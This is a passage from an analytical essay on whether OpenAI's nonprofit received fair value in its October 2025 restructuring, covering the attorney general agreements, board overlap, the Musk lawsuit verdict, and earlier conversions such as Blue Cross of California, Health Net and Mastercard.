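Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser for her review. The Delaware Department of Justice's announcement listed eight commitments that Jennings had obtained from OpenAI. They cover control, safety, the nonprofit's access to the company's technology and staff, and notice of changes in governance, but not the price. Jennings named fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as one of her aims, but the announcement did not disclose Moelis's conclusions.

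In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, relying on OpenAI's assurance that it was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. According to a later clause, he relied solely on information and assurances from OpenAI. The memorandum contains no valuation. His agreement was also conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts.

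Moelis analysed the transaction for Delaware's attorney general, so a 2026 commentary in Fortune may go too far in stating that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. But outsiders cannot tell whether Moelis put a price on the claim to profits above the caps or only checked that the overall terms were reasonable. Neither agreement includes figures the public could use to check the price.

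The memorandum covers control in much more detail. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can vote for directors. It must also give the nonprofit reasonable services and access to its technology for free, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if they disagree. These rights are part of what the nonprofit received, but they are as hard to price as the rights it gave up.

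The nonprofit's board may later give up the Class N shares that carry its control. It must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to a material reduction in the rights of those shares. The attorney general can hire experts to review the deal at the nonprofit's expense, which partly answers the worry about the attorney general's resources. The board could therefore still sell control for too little, but the attorney general should know in time to act.

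These protections depend on directors who mostly serve the company as well. The two boards were almost the same after the restructuring, as Wiblin and the lawyer Tyler Whitmer discussed in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Both agreements gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors did not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, had to stay off the company's board from the start, so OpenAI needed only one more such director by 28 October 2026. It is unclear whether it met that deadline. Even if it did, six members of an eight-person nonprofit board could still serve on both. The memorandum requires such directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide.

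Taylor has defended the close connection between the company and the nonprofit by arguing that the company's commercial success also increases the nonprofit's charitable impact, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That is a good reason for the two to cooperate in making the company more valuable, but it doesn't justify a close connection when they have to divide that value between them, as they did in October 2025.

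Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 was at least an attempt to do so, though it was reversed within days. If Weissman is right, the nonprofit's remaining control is worth less to the public than it appears from the agreements, and the nonprofit's shares had to make up more of the fair price.

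Scrutiny in California continued after the agreements. In 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate a contract under which OpenAI would buy computing equipment from Cerebras Systems, according to Lia Russell of The Sacramento Bee. The coalition called the contract evidence of "self-dealing" by senior OpenAI leaders. This is an allegation, but it shows how a charity could lose value without selling any shares. If a company overpays a business in which its managers have an interest, the company's shareholders bear the loss, and the Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. By July 2026 Bonta's office had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, according to the Fortune commentary.

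### Musk v. Altman

Musk's federal lawsuit could have led to a ruling on how OpenAI had treated its charitable assets. His claims included breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. OpenAI asked the court to reject all of them without a trial in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already considered the trust claim in March 2025, when she refused to block the restructuring before trial. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up".

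The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Michigan Public (2026) reported that on 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue. OpenAI had argued that he could not claim for any harm before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

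The court therefore decided nothing about the charitable assets. The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form shows the jurors answered only questions about the time limits. They made no finding on whether OpenAI held its property in trust, whether anyone had diverted it, or whether the nonprofit had received a fair price. Both sides still treated the verdict as support for their case. OpenAI's lawyer told the Daily Journal that the jury had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts". Musk wrote that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when they did it.

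Musk announced that he would appeal. Whatever the outcome, the verdict does not prevent the attorneys general from suing, since they were not parties to the case. California's Government Code gives its attorney general ten years to sue to recover charitable property, so the office could challenge the October 2025 exchange until 2035. Bonta's agreement not to object would make a challenge harder, unless it emerged that OpenAI had withheld material information about the price.

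## What earlier nonprofit conversions show

Most of the precedents for OpenAI's restructuring come from American health care. In the 1990s, many nonprofit hospitals, health insurers and health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide care through certain doctors for a flat fee, came under for-profit ownership. According to a 1996 article in The American Prospect, 18 nonprofit hospitals merged with for-profit businesses or were sold to them in 1993, and 176 in 1994. The article's author helped run the west coast office of Consumers Union, which campaigned to make converting companies pay charity the full amount they owed. In California alone, conversions created more than 20 health foundations with over $7 billion in assets, according to the university report *Health Philanthropy*.

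In Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025), Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the conversion of Blue Cross insurers the biggest precedent for OpenAI. Horwitz and colleagues and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation also cited Blue Cross.

### Blue Cross of California

Doctors and hospitals founded the Blue Cross plans in the 1930s under charitable charters. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, the plans at first insured anyone who applied and charged everyone in an area the same price in exchange for tax breaks. By the early 1990s, Blue Cross of California wanted to raise money from shareholders.

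Blue Cross began with what it called a "restructuring", moving about 90% of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and keeping 80% of the shares. It argued that it was not converting, and so did not have to endow a foundation, because the nonprofit would still exist and own most of WellPoint. California's Department of Corporations, which regulated HMOs, approved the plan in December 1992. WellPoint, which now had virtually all of Blue Cross's operations, hoped to raise more than $400 million from the public the next month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Stock Sale May Raise Record $400 Million* (1992).

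Phil Isenberg, who chaired the State Assembly's Judiciary Committee, then obtained a promise that Blue Cross would donate at least $5 million a year for 20 years. The minimum payments add up to $100 million, which is probably the first offer that other accounts mention, but at a discount rate of 10% they were worth only about $43 million at the time. The critics' figures were also far below the eventual payment. According to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, the California Medical Association suggested $500 million, while a lawyer for Isenberg's committee wanted "a reasonable percentage of $2.6 billion".

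A new corporations commissioner, Gary Mendoza, reopened the case. In August 1993 he asked Blue Cross how it would meet its charitable responsibilities, and by May 1994 he had made clear that its answers were inadequate. According to Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* (2013), the department decided that the transaction it had approved failed to protect the charitable assets. It hired independent consultants to advise on the company's value and how to set up the foundations. In Governing's view, Mendoza had the law on his side but also benefited from Blue Cross's political mistakes, which included offending Isenberg and the governor.

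In September 1994 Blue Cross offered to put all of the nonprofit's assets into a new foundation, but Blue Cross's own directors would have made up its board. The foundation could also have spent money on election campaigns or on research for the for-profit business. Consumer groups objected. The national Blue Cross association pressed for the old directors to keep control, and it had considerable leverage because it could withdraw the right to use the Blue Cross name.

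The final agreement created two foundations in 1996. The California Endowment had mostly new, independent directors. Most directors of the California HealthCare Foundation came from the old Blue Cross board, but its charter banned political activity and set strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the foundation could not change without the attorney general's approval.

The two foundations received over $3.2 billion in cash and shares, 32 times the first offer. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996) reported that WellPoint's shareholders would receive $10 a share. The nonprofit held 80 million shares, so $800 million of the cash came from this payment.

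WellPoint's share price later tripled, and Horwitz and colleagues noted that critics complained investors had gained even more than the charities. But the foundations had received shares too. Their endowments grew to more than $4 billion, and they also gave away more than $600 million in their first few years.

### Health Net and other underpaid charities

Thirty-two managers of Health Net, then California's second-largest HMO, offered to buy it for $108 million in 1991. The company's chairman, Roger Greaves, said the accounting firm Ernst & Young had reached that figure independently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*, Health Net had earned $42.6 million the previous year, so the price equalled about two and a half years of profit. A buyer had some reason for caution, because Health Net had lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988. But the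 managers would put in only $1.5 million of their own money, and Health Net itself would pay the rest over 15 years.

Once the plan became public, competing buyers made higher offers. The insurer Pacific Mutual bid $135 million, the investment group Shamrock $200 million and the hospital operator Humana $225 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. Health Net turned down all the outside bids, but the Department of Corporations asked it for a new valuation. When the conversion went through in February 1992, a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, received $300 million and 80% of the shares.

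Managers bought the other 20% for $1.5 million, which valued all of the shares at $7.5 million. Six months later Qual-Med, another HMO operator, claimed to have a contract to buy the foundation's stake, by then 73%, for about $400 million (Los Angeles Times, 1992). At that price per share, a 20% stake would have been worth about $110 million. The foundation denied that it had agreed to sell, and Qual-Med's price may have included a control premium, but neither comes close to explaining the difference between $110 million and $1.5 million.

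By April 1996 the managers' shares were worth about $315 million, and the foundation's assets were worth $800 million to $900 million. The charity did far better than it would have under the original offer, but it still received much too little for the fifth of the company that went to the managers.

Regulators had accepted some even lower valuations in the 1980s. The American Prospect gives four examples.

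| HMO | Value at conversion | Later market value | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHP | $38 million | $135 million, two years later | 3.6 times |
| PacifiCare | $360,000 in 1984 | $45 million, less than a year later | 125 times |
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 in 1984 | $20 million in 1986 | 200 times |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million in 1985 | $40 million in 1986 | 10 times |

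A higher price later does not prove that the first one was unfair, since a company may grow or raise new capital. FHP's increase could have come partly from growth, but growth is a poor explanation for PacifiCare's. In some conversions, regulators counted only tangible property and left out the company's name, contracts with doctors and list of subscribers. Pricing the OpenAI nonprofit's rights at the $21 million of net assets in the 2023 accounts would have repeated this mistake.

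Competing bids can correct a low valuation, but only if the seller allows them. When Colorado's Blue Cross plan put itself up for sale, the insurer Anthem first offered to pay $100 million to a health foundation, then raised its offer to $155 million to match another bidder. The price might have gone higher, but the plan had already agreed to pay Anthem large fees if it withdrew from the deal, which discouraged other buyers.

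Some charities recovered money after regulators had approved a deal. Georgia approved its Blue Cross plan's conversion in 1996 without considering any duty to charity. Nine consumer groups sued and in 1998 won a settlement of $70 million to $80 million for a new foundation. Kentucky's attorney general sued in 1997 over a 1993 merger and obtained $45 million. These cases suggest that the October 2025 agreements on OpenAI may not be final. But regulators in Georgia and Kentucky had ignored the charitable assets, whereas the attorneys general of Delaware and California spent months negotiating over OpenAI's.

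### How OpenAI differs from the health insurers

The health insurers were much easier to value than the nonprofit's claim on OpenAI's profits. They had members, premiums and a record of earnings, and competitors understood the business well enough to bid for it. WellPoint's shares also traded on the stock market. Investors had put a price on OpenAI as a whole, but the nonprofit's claim depended on profits above the caps on investors' returns. The cap for OpenAI's first investors was 100 times their investment, and Horwitz and colleagues pointed out that only ten companies in the past decade had exceeded that multiple.

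The nonprofit's share was also clearer at Blue Cross, because it already owned 80% of WellPoint in ordinary shares. The main dispute was whether it had to devote those shares to charity. OpenAI's leaders accepted that the nonprofit should receive full value, and the dispute was over how large a stake that required.

Payment in shares protects a charity when an appraiser undervalues the company. If the appraisal is a third of the company's true worth, a charity paid in cash loses two-thirds of what it is owed, while one that receives the right percentage of the shares loses nothing. That is why the 80% stake served Health Net's foundation so well. But shares do not protect a charity that receives too small a percentage, which is the main complaint about the OpenAI Foundation's 26%.

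Shares also leave a charity dependent on one company. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI plans to press the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations fall, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Blue Cross foundations received part of their endowment in cash and had to start spending quickly. They were to make at least $150 million in grants in 1996 and give away at least 5% of their combined assets each year after.

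The OpenAI Foundation has no minimum payout because it is a public charity. A 5% minimum would require about $6.5 billion a year on a $130 billion stake. The Foundation granted $41 million in 2025, though it held its new shares for only the last two months of that year.

Independence is a larger difference. Bell told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the earlier conversions established that independent boards must protect charitable assets, and that OpenAI and its Foundation are "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles". Blue Cross and its foundations were less separate than this contrast implies. According to the Los Angeles Business Journal, the California HealthCare Foundation, where old Blue Cross directors held a majority, initially held $2.1 billion, while the more independent California Endowment received $900 million. Still, the commissioner made independence part of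 the deal and oversaw the selection of new directors.

In October 2026, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. The appointment in September of Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, had brought the number of directors who were not on the company's board up to the required two.

Weissman made a similar objection to OpenAI's December 2024 plan, under which the company would have given shares to an affiliated nonprofit. He told Marketplace that OpenAI proposed to make the payment "basically by paying themselves", and he wanted the money to go to one or more independent foundations. That remedy worked for health insurers because their charitable purpose did not depend on owning an insurance company. Under the legal doctrine of *cy pres*, a charity that changes its function must use its assets for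 a purpose as close as possible to the original one. Paying for clinics and health care for the poor is reasonably close to the purpose of a nonprofit health insurer.

Even for insurers, the money paid to a foundation may not have replaced everything lost in a conversion. In 1995 the newly for-profit Blue Cross business in California spent about 73% of its revenue on health care, while the nonprofit HMO Kaiser spent about 97%. This compares two companies, not Blue Cross before and after its conversion, so the conversion may not have caused the difference. Still, the difference explains why some people cared about who controlled an insurer as well as how much its foundation received.

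Control matters much more to the OpenAI nonprofit's purpose. An independent foundation could pay for safety research, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. Copying the Blue Cross settlement would therefore have made the nonprofit independent by giving up the power it most needed.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark both controls pharmaceutical companies and uses its ownership to pay for research and health programmes. Critics of OpenAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Novo Nordisk Foundation, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants each year. The OpenAI Foundation could move closer to this model by appointing more directors who are separate from the company. It could also sell some of its shares without weakening its control.

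### The Mastercard comparison

Mastercard is another popular comparison. In *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*, Kelsey Piper described it as the most prominent case of a nonprofit becoming a for-profit company. According to Piper, Mastercard began as a "nonprofit collaboration among banks" and founded the Mastercard Foundation, now worth $47 billion, on its way to becoming a public company.

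But not every nonprofit is a charity. Businesses can form a nonprofit, such as a trade association, to serve their common interests without dedicating its property to the public. A collaboration among banks sounds like one of these, and Piper gives no evidence that Mastercard ever held charitable assets. If it did not, the law on charitable assets did not require the banks to pay anything to charity, and the foundation's endowment was a gift that could have been any size. Mastercard is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI's nonprofit was owed.
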